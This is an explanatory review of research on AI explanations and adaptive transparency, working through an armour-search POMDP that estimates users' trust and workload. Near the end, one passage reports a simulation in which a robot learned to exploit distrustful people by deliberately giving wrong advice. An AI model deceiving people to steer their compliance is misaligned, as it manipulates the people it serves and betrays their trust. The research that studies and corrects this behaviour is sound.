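The written directions also help test whether explanations persuade people by their content or just by being there. The directions were hard to follow, so if people took any explanation as a sign that the answer was right, they should have increased over-reliance. In an unplanned analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in over-reliance between written directions and no explanation. However, they had designed the task to keep trust from affecting the results, for instance by calling the AI's answers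 "suggestions" and not telling participants how accurate it was. The mere presence of an explanation might matter more in a product that presents its explanations as proof of expertise.

A maze is also unusually easy to check, because a path through a wall is always wrong and anyone who follows it will find the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues because judging reviews was too easy and the LSAT explanations were too complicated. That may be part of the reason, but a two-sentence argument takes little effort to read. The bigger problem is that the arguments for wrong answers looked much like the arguments for right ones, and checking helps only if an explanation looks different when the answer is wrong.

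Making advice easier to check may not improve decisions. In the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, the fuller display apparently made checking easier, yet people rejected no more of the wrong advice. This fits the cost-benefit account if participants still thought checking wasn't worth the effort, but without a separate measure of what they expected to gain from it, almost any result would fit.

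### A middle amount of information

A smaller experiment found that too much information can also damage trust. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) compared three levels of transparency in an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. According to an article in The Living Library, an online digest, students at the medium level read a paragraph explaining the grading process. Students at the high level also saw the raw scores from their peers and exactly how the algorithm had adjusted them.

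The amount of information affected trust only among students who got a lower grade than they expected. These students trusted the system less unless they received an explanation, but the most detailed explanation cancelled that benefit. This is useful evidence for adapting transparency to the user, because the same display had different effects on people in different states.

The study is less useful for deciding how much to show. WARC, a marketing research service, gives the sample as 103 students, which is about 34 for each level and fewer when disappointed students are counted separately. The students had no recommendation to accept or reject, so lower trust didn't make a decision worse. The high level also differed from the medium one in the kind of information shown, as well as the amount. Disappointed students who saw the raw scores may have lost trust because they found a specific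 reason to object to the adjustment, rather than because they were overloaded.

### Does explanation wear down the sense of control?

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose a theory of why the best amount of explanation should be intermediate and should change over time. They argue that reading an explanation leads users to question their own judgement, which takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. When the load exceeds what users can handle, they feel less in control of the decision and eventually stop using the aid.

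The theory represents the user's sense of control, which Margondai and Mouloua call autonomy, as a quantity *A* that drifts and fluctuates:

d*A* = μ(*I*) *A* d*t* + σ *A* d*W*

μ(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

Here *I* is the amount of information, from 0 to 5. The drift μ(*I*) is the average rate at which autonomy grows or shrinks, d*W* is a random disturbance, and σ, set at 0.2, is the size of the disturbances. The drift is about 4% per unit of time at *I* = 1, becomes negative at about *I* = 1.53, and is −26% at *I* = 4.

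Autonomy starts at 1, and a user who can hold four items in working memory gives up when it falls to 0.5. At *I* = 4, this takes 2.48 time units on average. Margondai and Mouloua treat one unit as roughly ten minutes, so the predicted time is about 25 minutes. Users with more working memory should last longer.

They then calculated when a system should supply information and simulated 1,000 users under each of three policies. The adaptive policy gave a decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for maximum transparency and 4.1 for no transparency. But 47% of the simulated users gave up under the adaptive policy, compared with 10% under no transparency and 96% under maximum transparency.

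None of these results come from data on people. Margondai and Mouloua chose the constants to fit their reading of earlier research. Their validation compares simulated users with the equations that generated them, which can show that the program works but not that the theory is true. A moderate amount of information comes out best because they assumed a formula in which decision quality rises and then falls as information increases. They say that experiments with people are under way.

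The paper is also inconsistent in two places. Its formula for decision quality, 10*I* × exp(−0.04*I*²), peaks at about *I* = 3.5, but the paper reports a peak at 2. The paper also recommends giving more information to users who feel in control and withholding it from users who are depleted. However, its approximate threshold for supplying information, 3.2 − 1.5*A*, is 1.7 for a user with full autonomy and 2.45 for one about to give up, so the depleted user would receive more.

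The human evidence they cite for a middle optimum is also weak. By their account, physicians in one study performed at 55% with explanations of a whole model and at 81–87% with explanations of individual cases. This compares two kinds of explanation, not two amounts of the same kind. They cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues for the rise and fall itself, but Vasconcelos and colleagues describe that study as a test of interfaces that force people to think before accepting advice, and don't mention a rise and fall.

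The theory also seems to predict the wrong mistake. Margondai and Mouloua expect depleted users to accept less of the AI's advice and eventually abandon it, but in the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula stayed closer to a badly wrong prediction. The theory could still be right about long sessions, where fatigue can build up. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's sense of control during the task and check whether it falls before they give up and whether it predicts giving up better than workload does.

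### Why one dial cannot treat both

The natural remedy for overload is to show less. Users who over-rely on the system need different information, such as evidence against its answer or a sign of what it ignored. A controller that can only adjust the amount of explanation cannot provide both remedies.

A user may accept a wrong LSAT answer because the AI's argument for it is convincing. Raising transparency adds more argument for the same answer. Lowering it removes the argument, but also the help that explanations give when the AI is right, and people often accept wrong answers even without an explanation. Neither change gives the user a reason to doubt this particular answer. The autonomy theory has the same limitation because *I* measures only the amount of information, not whether it supports or contradicts an answer, and the theory does not include wrong advice.

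A system that adjusts its transparency also needs a reliable signal of the user's state. A persuaded user and an overloaded one may both accept a wrong recommendation, so compliance does not distinguish between them. Response time might help if overloaded users are slow, but a user who has given up reading can answer as quickly as one who is convinced.

Tailoring the content to the user doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems explain why a recommendation makes sense in the user's field instead of how the algorithm calculated it. In its example, a system recommends a change in medication and lists numerical weights for age, blood pressure and kidney function, but the practitioner needs the medical reasoning. The proposal draws on fieldwork with six nursing staff and interviews with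 six AI experts, which did not test whether such explanations improve people's decisions.

Such explanations might well reduce overload. But Meske and colleagues also favour plausibility in context over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate, and plausible explanations of wrong recommendations misled people in the LSAT task. Meske and colleagues recognise that keeping explanations faithful is an open problem.

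The red message in the apartment experiment gave people a reason to doubt the price in only a few words. To produce such a message, a system has to recognise unusual cases, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to do this. A controller with that ability could choose what to show as well as how much, and could give a busy user one short reason for doubt instead of a full explanation.

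## How can a model estimate trust and workload together?

In their armour experiment, Akash and colleagues estimated trust and workload with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Their model is small enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see what its estimates of "trust" and "workload" measure.

### The parts of a POMDP

A POMDP builds on a simpler model, the Markov process, which moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The weather would be a Markov process with two states, wet and dry, if the chance of rain tomorrow depended only on whether it rained today.

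A Markov *decision* process also has actions, which change the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards, which measure how good the results are. It is *partially observable* if the decision-maker cannot see the current state and must infer it from observations. For example, someone in a windowless office could infer whether it was raining from how many colleagues arrived with wet umbrellas.

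*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applied this idea to a robot and a person working as a team. The robot can observe the state of the task but not its partner's trust, so it maintains a belief about that trust and updates it from the partner's actions. It chooses its next action based on this belief and the state of the task. In the armour model, the controller instead chooses how much information to display with the robot's advice, and workload is a second hidden state.

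| Part of the POMDP | In the armour model |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The recommendation (light or heavy armour), whether the previous recommendation was right, and the transparency level (low, medium or high) |
| Observations | Whether the participant agrees with the recommendation, and how many seconds they take to respond |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of moving from one state to another after each action |
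| Emission probabilities | The chance of each observation in each state |
| Rewards and discount factor | Penalties for lost time, and how much future penalties count |

The term "actions" is slightly misleading because the controller can choose only the transparency level. The robot's recommendation depends on what it detects, and whether its last recommendation was right depends on its reliability. Both count as actions because, like the transparency level, they can change the participant's state. The rewards matter for choosing a display but not for estimating trust and workload.

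### The task behind the data

Each participant completed a short tutorial and then three missions of 15 buildings, one mission at each transparency level, in random order. Before each building, the robot recommended light or heavy armour and the participant chose which to wear. Searching in heavy armour took about 7 seconds and was always safe. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, but if gunmen were present, the participant was injured and lost another 20 seconds recovering.

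Half the buildings contained gunmen. The robot was wrong 30% of the time, and its errors were equally likely to be false alarms or missed gunmen. Participants did not know how often it was wrong.

The low-transparency display showed only the robot's report and recommendation, the medium-transparency display added the danger bar, and the high-transparency display added the thermal images.

After the researchers excluded participants for very slow responses, 196 of the 221 remained, with data from 588 missions and 8,820 decisions.

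The time penalties make it hard to interpret these decisions as signs of trust. When the robot recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance that gunmen were present. Following the advice therefore added 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour added 7. A participant who knew exactly how reliable the robot was, and had no other information, would have finished fastest by wearing heavy armour every time. They would have rejected every recommendation of light armour and accepted every recommendation of heavy armour without changing their opinion of the robot.

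### Fitting the probabilities

Akash and colleagues assumed that one set of probabilities could describe everyone. They looked for the probabilities that made the recorded behaviour most likely, using a different method for each half of the model.

The trust model's probabilities were estimated with a version of the Baum-Welch algorithm extended to handle actions, which the usual version does not include. The algorithm starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses it to calculate how likely each hidden state was at each building. It then treats those results as weighted counts, calculates better probabilities from them, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

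This method was not feasible for workload because response times are continuous and do not follow a normal curve. The researchers used a genetic algorithm instead. It generates many candidate sets of values, scores them by how well they explain the data, and produces new candidates by combining and randomly changing the best ones.

Williams, Yuh and Jain later used a genetic algorithm to fit a whole model of this kind in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (2023). They cite evidence that genetic algorithms depend less on the initial guess than Baum-Welch does and are less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

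Fitting the model produces two unlabelled states that lead to different behaviour, and the researchers have to name them. Williams and colleagues chose names based on earlier findings about trust and reliance. In the armour model, "high trust" is the state in which participants nearly always agreed with the robot, and "low trust" is the state in which they nearly always disagreed.

### Updating the belief about trust

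At each building, the model updates its belief in two steps. First it predicts how the recommendation and the display will change the participant's state. Then it corrects the prediction using what the participant does. For an action *a* and an observation *o*:

new belief in *s*′ ∝ P(*o* | *s*′) × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × old belief in *s*

The sum is the prediction. It adds up the ways of reaching the new state *s*′ from each possible old state *s*. The term in front, P(*o* | *s*′), is the correction. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to 100%.

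Suppose a participant rejects the robot's first recommendation. The fitted model starts with an 87.14% belief in high trust, which Akash and colleagues consider consistent with earlier findings that people tend to trust automation before they have any experience of it. Leaving out the prediction step to keep the arithmetic simple, the update is:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the decision | 87.14% | 12.86% |
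| Chance of disagreeing in this state | 2.13% | 99.71% |
| The two multiplied | 1.86% | 12.82% |
| Belief after scaling to 100% | 12.6% | 87.4% |

One disagreement by the participant cuts the estimated probability that trust is high from 87% to about 13%, whereas agreement would have raised it to 99.96%.

Adding the prediction step back rarely changes the conclusion. A disagreement is about 47 times as likely in the low-trust state as in the high-trust state, so the estimated probability of high trust can stay above 50% after a disagreement only if the predicted probability was above about 98%. An agreement is even stronger evidence, because it is more than 300 times as likely in the high-trust state as in the low-trust state.

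### Whether this is trust

In this model, "trust" is therefore almost the same as the participant's latest decision to comply. The transition probabilities mostly describe how likely someone is to comply with the next recommendation, given whether they complied with the last one. That could still be useful, because a controller has to predict whether the user will follow advice. But it is narrower than the usual meaning of trust, which is the belief that the robot will help.

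The trust estimate can also swing back and forth when a person's attitude probably would not. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the fitted probability of moving to high trust was above 91%. Someone who rejected light armour at one building and accepted heavy armour at the next would therefore appear to distrust the robot and then trust it moments later. A participant who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would produce the same pattern.

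Akash and colleagues call the high rate of agreement with heavy-armour recommendations over-trust and attribute it to caution. Participants preferred risking a loss of 4 seconds to risking a loss of 20. But if caution explains the choice, trust may not be needed to explain it.

A person's decision to rely on a machine can also depend on their self-confidence. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 340 people steered a penguin around obstacles in an online game. Before each of ten rounds, they chose whether to turn on an automated assistant that adjusted their steering. The fitted model had four states, one for each combination of high or low trust and high or low self-confidence.

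When self-confidence was high, participants in the high-trust state turned the assistant on 89% of the time, and those in the low-trust state left it off 90% of the time. When self-confidence was low, the choice was close to 50/50 whatever the level of trust, so the choice alone is weak evidence of an unconfident user's trust. The armour model cannot represent this effect of self-confidence, though its error may not be as large, because taking advice about armour is a different task from accepting help with steering.

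Williams and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust after every round. The model's estimates matched these ratings better than chance but far from perfectly. The armour researchers instead tested their model by its effect on decisions and response times, which can show whether the estimates are useful but not whether they measure trust.

### Inferring workload from response time

The workload part of the model uses response time as its only observation. Akash and colleagues described response times with an ex-Gaussian curve because most responses in such experiments are fairly quick and a few are very slow, which a symmetrical normal curve describes badly. The ex-Gaussian describes the sum of two random numbers, one from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and the other from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The exponential part produces the long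 tail of slow responses.

Each workload state has its own curve. The average response time is μ + τ:

| State | μ | σ | τ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 0.27 s | 0.30 s | 0.43 s | 0.70 s |
| High workload | 0.72 s | 0.27 s | 2.25 s | 2.97 s |

The curves cross at about 1.19 seconds. A faster response is evidence of low workload, and a slower one is evidence of high workload. The model starts with a 69.03% belief in high workload, which the researchers say is to be expected because participants first have to get used to the system. The effect of one response on that belief, calculated from the fitted curves and again leaving out the prediction step, is:

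| Response time | Belief in high workload |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 17% |
| 1 s | 58% |
| 1.19 s | 69% (unchanged) |
| 2 s | 91% |
| 3 s | 99% |

Response time provides more graded evidence than compliance does. A response of about a second hardly changes the estimate, while any single decision to agree or disagree nearly determines the estimate of trust.

The ex-Gaussian is a convenient way to describe response times rather than a theory of how people decide. Some researchers have linked its exponential part to decision-making and its normal part to everything else, but this link is unproven. The low-workload curve assigns about a 5% probability to response times below zero, which are impossible, but this has little effect on the updates.

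A bigger problem is that the model uses the same two curves for every transparency level. Looking through seven thermal images takes longer than reading one recommendation. A participant who spends three seconds on the images therefore appears to have high workload, even if they find the task easy, while one who ignores the images and responds in half a second appears to have low workload. The model can't distinguish effort from reading time, which matters because it is meant to decide how much people should have to read.

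### How transparency changed the estimates

Akash and colleagues fitted separate transition probabilities for each transparency level in each of four situations. The situations differed in whether the robot recommended light or heavy armour and whether its previous recommendation was right or wrong.

In three of the four situations, high transparency was the level most likely to move a participant from high trust to low, and low transparency was the least likely to move a participant from low trust to high. The exception was when the robot recommended heavy armour after it had been wrong. So whether more transparency raised or lowered trust depended partly on how much the participant already trusted the robot.

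The researchers say that high transparency lowered trust because the images helped participants catch faulty recommendations and so calibrate their trust. This is plausible, since participants also made their best decisions at high transparency. But the transition probabilities alone cannot show it, because the model includes whether the robot's previous recommendation was right but not whether the current one is, so rejecting good advice and rejecting bad advice both count as a move to low trust.

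When participants' workload was low, greater transparency generally made it more likely to become high. When their workload was already high, high transparency was the most likely to keep it there, but medium transparency was better than low at reducing it. Akash and colleagues suggest that the low-transparency display gave people too little information to decide, which confused them and slowed them down. If so, a controller that always showed busy users as little as possible would sometimes make them slower.

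Participants were also more likely to move to high workload after a light-armour recommendation than after a heavy-armour one. The researchers think people considered light-armour recommendations more carefully because they could lose 20 seconds by following a wrong one.

The probabilities come from missions in which the transparency level never changed. The result for medium transparency therefore means that people who had the medium display throughout a mission were more likely to speed up after a slow response than people who had the low display throughout. It does not show that switching displays would help a busy person. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits any effect of switching.

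Some of the probabilities are also estimated from fairly little data. Each combination of transparency level and recommendation had, on average, only about 410 decisions that followed wrong advice from the robot, and the fitting had to divide these between two hidden states. The researchers report each probability without a margin of error, so small differences between transparency levels may not be real.

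### What changed from the first version

An earlier version of the model, in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* (Akash, Polson and colleagues, 2019), gave simpler results. Higher transparency was more likely to raise trust when trust was low and to reduce it when trust was already high. High transparency was always likely to increase workload. In the 2020 model, the trust result roughly holds, but with the exceptions, and medium transparency can relieve workload better than low transparency.

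The experiment changed in several ways between the two versions. Akash, Reid and Jain (2019), in the companion paper of the same title, describe the original set-up:

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants used for fitting | 79 | 196 |
| Buildings per mission | 14 | 15 |
| Robot's accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Search with full protection | 15 s | 7 s |
| Search with less protection | 5 s | 3 s |
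| Extra time lost to an injury | 2 minutes | 20 s |
| Response time in the model | Fast, medium or slow | Exact time, with ex-Gaussian curves |

The researchers also redesigned the interface, and with so many changes at once, it is impossible to say which produced the new results. Using exact response times was probably an improvement, because sorting them into three groups discards information. The shorter injury penalty reduced the average time lost by following a recommendation to go without full protection, though rejecting that advice was still faster on average. In the 2019 task, going without protective gear on the robot's advice took an average of 5 + 0.2 × 120 = 29 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for wearing it.

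### Two estimates side by side

The model estimates trust and workload at the same time, but neither estimate affects the other. Akash and colleagues assumed that, after a given action, trust and workload change independently of each other. They also assumed that trust affects only compliance and workload affects only response time. The probability of any combined state is then the product of its trust probability and its workload probability.

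For example, if a participant takes three seconds to reject the first recommendation, the two updates above give a 12.6% belief in high trust and a 98.6% belief in high workload. Multiplying them gives:

| | High workload | Low workload |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Low trust | 86.1% | 1.3% |

Assuming that trust and workload don't affect each other makes the model much easier to fit. Separate models have 48 transition probabilities to estimate from the 8,820 decisions, while a model that let trust and workload affect each other freely would have 144.

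However, it also discards useful evidence. At high transparency, a participant who agrees with the robot after half a second has probably accepted its advice without checking. One who agrees after ten seconds may have checked all seven images and reached the same conclusion. The first participant seems to trust the robot more, yet the model gives both the same trust estimate. Similarly, an overloaded participant may accept advice to save effort, and the model would count this as high trust.

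Akash and colleagues recognise that trust and workload may affect each other directly. Akash's doctoral dissertation, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, analyses these interactions to strengthen the model. The driving model by Akash and colleagues includes them from the start.

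## How does the controller choose what to show?

To choose a display, the controller needs estimates of the user's trust and workload, a reward function that scores the possible results, and a method for finding the display with the best expected score. In the armour experiment, the reward function counts lost seconds. The choices that Akash and colleagues made in writing it influenced the display as much as their estimates of the participant's state did.

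### The price of following advice

Akash and colleagues scored each decision by the time it cost the participant:

| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 s | 23 s |
| Heavy armour | 7 s | 7 s |

The controller does not know whether gunmen are present, so it has to use averages. The chance of gunmen was 30% after a recommendation of light armour and 70% after one of heavy armour. The expected costs, calculated from these figures, are:

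- Accepting "light": 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 s
- Rejecting "light": 7 s
- Accepting "heavy": 7 s
- Rejecting "heavy": 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 23 = 17 s

A participant who trusts the robot blindly loses 2 seconds on average each time it recommends light armour, but makes the right choice each time it recommends heavy armour. A participant who distrusts it blindly avoids the 2-second loss but loses 10 seconds when it recommends heavy armour. A controller that always tried to raise trust, or always tried to lower it, would be wrong about half the time.

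A POMDP needs a reward for each hidden state, so the researchers converted these costs using the fitted chances of agreeing in each trust state. Since people nearly always agreed in one state and nearly always disagreed in the other, the results are close to the costs of always accepting and always rejecting:

| Advice | Expected cost, high trust | Expected cost, low trust | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|
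| Light armour | 8.96 s | 7.01 s | Low trust, by 1.95 s |
| Heavy armour | 7.21 s | 16.97 s | High trust, by 9.76 s |

In the fitted model, a "heavy" recommendation nearly always leads to high trust, so the participant rarely carries distrust over from "light" advice to the next "heavy" recommendation, where it would do a lot of harm. The controller can therefore encourage distrust of "light" advice at one building with little harm at the next.

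### Balancing correct decisions against speed

Akash and colleagues also counted time spent deciding as lost time. They gave each workload state a penalty equal to its average response time, so high workload adds 2.27 seconds per building to the penalty.

They combined the two parts with a weight, ζ (zeta), between 0 and 1:

total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × response-time reward

They calculated a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a display to every possible belief, for each of three values of ζ. The effect of ζ is clearest for "light" advice, where a fuller display may have one good result (less trust) and one bad one (more workload). Multiplying the differences above by the weights gives:

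| ζ | Gain from low instead of high trust | Cost of high instead of low workload |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.11 |

A display that was certain to produce both effects would do slightly more harm than good at ζ = 0.50, but almost nine times as much good as harm at ζ = 0.91.

Real displays only change the probabilities of low trust and high workload. Suppose a fuller display raises the chance of low trust by *x* percentage points and of high workload by *y*. For the current building alone, the fuller display is worth showing if *x* is more than about 1.2 times *y* at ζ = 0.50, or more than about a ninth of *y* at ζ = 0.91.

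A weight of ζ = 0.50 fits the participants' goal of finishing each mission as fast as possible. Both parts of the reward are in seconds, so weighting them equally amounts to minimising total time. At ζ = 0.91, a second lost through a bad decision counts about ten times as much as a second spent thinking, and at 0.95, 19 times as much. Akash and colleagues recommend a higher weight where a correct decision matters more than a quick one. That is sensible for a real search, where being shot is worse than a 20-second delay, but choosing ζ then requires a judgement about what matters, which can't be derived from data on the participants.

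### Finding the best display

A display also affects later buildings, because it changes the state in which the participant reaches them. An exact solution would have to plan over every belief the controller might come to hold. Akash and colleagues considered this possible for their small model, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of actions and observations. They instead used an approximation called Q-MDP, which works as follows:

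1. **Pretend that the states are visible.** The method calculates the long-run value of each transparency level as if the controller could see whether trust and workload were high or low. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve. The resulting value of taking an action in a state is known as its Q-value.
2. **Average over the belief.** The real controller has only probabilities, so it multiplies each state's Q-value by the probability of that state and adds up the results.
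3. **Take the best level.** The controller displays the level with the highest average.

The first step requires a discount factor, which sets how much future penalties count. Akash and colleagues used 15/16, or 0.9375, because each mission had 15 buildings. A penalty 15 buildings ahead then counts about 38% as much as the same penalty now. The calculation sets no limit on the number of buildings, so even at the end of a mission the controller accounts for buildings that the participant will never search.

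The controller sets the transparency level, but it cannot control what the robot recommends or whether the previous recommendation was right. The first step also has to account for these events, so the researchers averaged over them using their known probabilities. Light and heavy recommendations are equally likely, and the previous recommendation was wrong 30% of the time.

The equations for the value of future buildings assume that the controller will pick a transparency level before it knows the recommendation, but in the experiment it picked the level afterwards. The calculation therefore somewhat underestimates how well the controller can do later, though this may not change which level comes out best.

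An invented example shows how steps 2 and 3 produce a threshold. Suppose workload is known, the advice is "light", and the expected long-run costs are:

| Display | If trust is high | If trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 108 | 102 |
| High | 107 | 106 |

The controller shows the display with the lower average penalty. If it estimates a 50% chance that the user's trust is high, the average is 105 for the medium-transparency display and 106.5 for the high-transparency display, so it shows the medium one. At 90%, the averages are 107.4 and 106.9, so it shows the high one. The two are equal at 80%. The threshold is well above 50% because the high display helps only a little when trust is high and does more harm when trust is low.

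### Acting without trying to learn

Q-MDP plans as if all uncertainty about the user will disappear after the next action. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994) that such policies never act to gain information, so they perform worse than the optimal policy in many settings.

Their paper illustrates the value of information with a puzzle. Someone stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. They can open a door or, for a small penalty, listen for the tiger. Listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The best policy is to listen until they have heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, then open that other door.

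If waiting were also an option and cost nothing, Q-MDP would wait instead of listening, because it assumes the tiger's position will be known at the next step either way. Waiting brings no new information, so Q-MDP would keep waiting forever.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that under Q-MDP, the controller learns only as a side effect of actions chosen for other reasons. The method's forecasts are also too optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that the value Q-MDP assigns to a belief is an upper bound on what even the best policy could achieve, because the method assumes knowledge that the controller will not have.

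How much this matters depends on the problem. According to *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018), such methods work quite well when actions that are rewarding anyway also provide the necessary information. The armour task is like this because participants must respond to every recommendation, and each decision leaves the estimate of trust nearly certain. The assumption that trust will soon be visible is therefore almost true, though the same assumption is less accurate for workload.

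The larger loss probably comes from the model itself. A controller could in principle use a display as a test, by showing the thermal images and checking whether the participant took time to look. The fitted model cannot represent such a test because it treats responses the same way at every transparency level, so an exact solution of the model would not account for it either.

Exact or near-exact planning over beliefs is practical when the model is small. *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes a robot that collects items while a human supervisor watches and may interrupt. The researchers planned over the robot's belief about the supervisor's trust, without the Q-MDP shortcut. Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help in simple conditions, while in complex ones it asks until the probability of high trust passes about 0.73 and then works alone. Like the armour controller's rule,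 this is a threshold on a belief, but the calculation behind it accounts for the robot's future uncertainty.

### The three policies

At ζ = 0.50, the policy uses medium transparency most of the time and never uses high. The details depend on the advice and on whether the previous recommendation was right:

| Advice | Previous advice | Display at ζ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Wrong | Medium when trust and workload both appear high, otherwise low |
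| Light | Right | The same, but medium starts at a lower probability of high trust |
| Heavy | Wrong | Medium when trust appears low, and again when it appears high |
| Heavy | Right | Low when trust appears high and workload low, otherwise mostly medium |

Akash and colleagues explain the medium display for "light" advice as a guard against over-trust, which is more likely when the robot has just been right. For "heavy" advice, the policy aims to build or keep trust. The medium display was best at moving people from low trust to high, and the low display was best at keeping trust high when the robot had just been right. The medium display was also better at relieving high workload, which explains why the policy often gives busy people more than the minimum transparency. High transparency would have slowed their responses too much.

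At ζ = 0.91 and ζ = 0.95, thinking time counts for much less, and the policies switch to high transparency when trust is very probably high. They use it more at 0.95 than at 0.91. The researchers again cite over-trust, since a participant inclined to accept anything should see the images first. Under the reward function, this reason applies only to "light" advice, because accepting "heavy" advice without looking already earns the highest reward.

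The trust estimate mostly follows the participant's last decision, so the rule "show the images when trust is very probably high" is in practice close to "show the images if the participant accepted the last recommendation". Someone who alternated between accepting and rejecting recommendations could see the display change at almost every building. Akash and colleagues report that transparency sometimes changed rapidly.

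The 2019 version of the controller shows how much the policy depends on the reward. Akash and colleagues solved that model with two reward functions. The first gave a penalty of 1 for low trust and 1 for high workload. The second added penalties for mistakes, with 25 for wearing protective gear when there was no danger and 250 for going without it when there was. This one-to-ten ratio is close to the ratio of time lost, which was 10 seconds for unnecessary gear and 110 seconds for an injury.

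When the robot reported no danger, the controller with the simple reward showed the detailed display more often to people who seemed to distrust the robot, to win them over. With penalties for mistakes, it showed that display more often to people who seemed to trust the robot, to make them check. Both policies used the same fitted model of participants' behaviour, so the difference came from the rewards. A designer who asks for more trust and less workload will therefore get a system that gives its fullest explanations to users who distrust it and less detail to those who trust it too much.

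### Good advice, bad advice and the same response

Rewarding correct decisions is better than rewarding trust, but the armour reward has a weakness that Akash and colleagues do not list among the limits of their model. It follows from the equation that turns decisions into rewards for trust states:

expected reward = Σ P(response | trust) × P(situation | advice) × reward(response, situation)

The sum covers both responses (agreeing and disagreeing) and both situations (gunmen and no gunmen). The chance of agreeing depends only on trust, so it is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, and whether the participant has seen one line of text or seven thermal images. The 2019 paper states this assumption in its proof, which treats the true situation as independent of what the participant concludes about it.

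The model assumes that participants are as likely to agree with bad advice as with good, which in signal detection theory means a sensitivity (d′) of zero. Only their overall rate of agreement can change. But the main purpose of thermal images is to let people tell good advice from bad.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the images lead a participant to accept 90% of correct "light" recommendations and only 20% of wrong ones. Since 70% of the advice is correct, the participant accepts 69% of it overall:

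| "Light" advice | Response | Share of cases | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 63% | 3 s |
| Right | Reject | 7% | 7 s |
| Wrong | Accept | 6% | 23 s |
| Wrong | Reject | 24% | 7 s |

The average is 5.4 seconds. The reward equation includes only the overall rate of agreement, so it gives 0.69 × 9 + 0.31 × 7 = 8.4 seconds, the same as for someone who saw no images and accepted 69% of the advice at random. The calculation omits the 3 seconds that the images save.

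Under the same assumption that agreement is unrelated to correctness, no pattern of trust can bring the average time lost per decision below 7 seconds, which is what a participant loses by ignoring the robot and wearing heavy armour every time. Measured by its own reward, the controller therefore can't improve decisions beyond what participants could achieve without the robot. A participant who always recognised bad advice would lose an average of 5 seconds.

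This reward can still lead the controller to choose high transparency, but for the wrong reason. After "light" advice, high transparency scores better because it makes people more likely to disagree, including with correct advice. Raising ζ does not solve the problem, because it only adds weight to a quantity that leaves out the main benefit of the images. The policies probably also use high transparency too little at ζ = 0.50. In the invented example, the missing 3 seconds exceed the 2.3-second difference between high and low workload.

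A reward based only on task results can have stranger effects when the machine controls more than its display. In the simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), people with low trust tended to do the opposite of what a robot recommended. A robot that planned only for the task reward learned to exploit this by deliberately giving them the wrong recommendation. To correct this, the paper proposes a bonus for actions that gain trust, and the bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. The armour controller cannot change the robot's advice, so it cannot deceive anyone in this way. But it also chooses its display for the effect on compliance, and its calculation does not include whether the participant understands the situation better.

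A more direct correction to the armour model would let the chance of agreeing depend on the display and on whether the advice is right. With two trust states, three transparency levels, and right or wrong advice, this means estimating 12 probabilities of agreement instead of two. The experiment should have enough data, since each transparency level had roughly 440 decisions about wrong "light" recommendations alone. The controller would not need the correctness of the current advice as an input, because it could average over the robot's 70% reliability, as it already does for the presence of gunmen.

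## Has adaptive transparency done better than a fixed display?

The evidence so far gives limited support to the claim that adaptive transparency does better than a fixed display. In one set of experiments, people made better use of an AI's advice when it adapted its explanations to their trust than when it explained every answer or none. But neither those experiments nor the tests of the armour controller included a condition in which people got the same displays at moments unrelated to their state, so we can't tell whether the timing mattered.

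### Testing the armour controller

Akash and colleagues tested their three policies in two more online experiments with the same task. Each participant completed three missions in random order.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the study | 120 people | 104 people |
| Kept after very slow responders were excluded | 100 | 97 |
| Adaptive missions | ζ = 0.50 and ζ = 0.95 | ζ = 0.91 |
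| Fixed missions | High transparency | Medium and high transparency |

The researchers analysed these missions together with those of the 196 people whose data they had used to fit the model. They scored each mission on the two parts of the controller's reward, decisions and response time. The transparency policy significantly affected both the decision reward (χ²(6) = 229.62) and the response-time reward (χ²(6) = 230.07). Comparing six policies would normally give five degrees of freedom rather than six, but both effects would be significant either way.

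These tests show only that the six policies did not all perform alike. Three of the six kept transparency at a fixed level, and these already differed from each other. High transparency led to the best decisions, while low and medium transparency led to faster ones. The tests could therefore have been significant even if adapting the display had no benefit.

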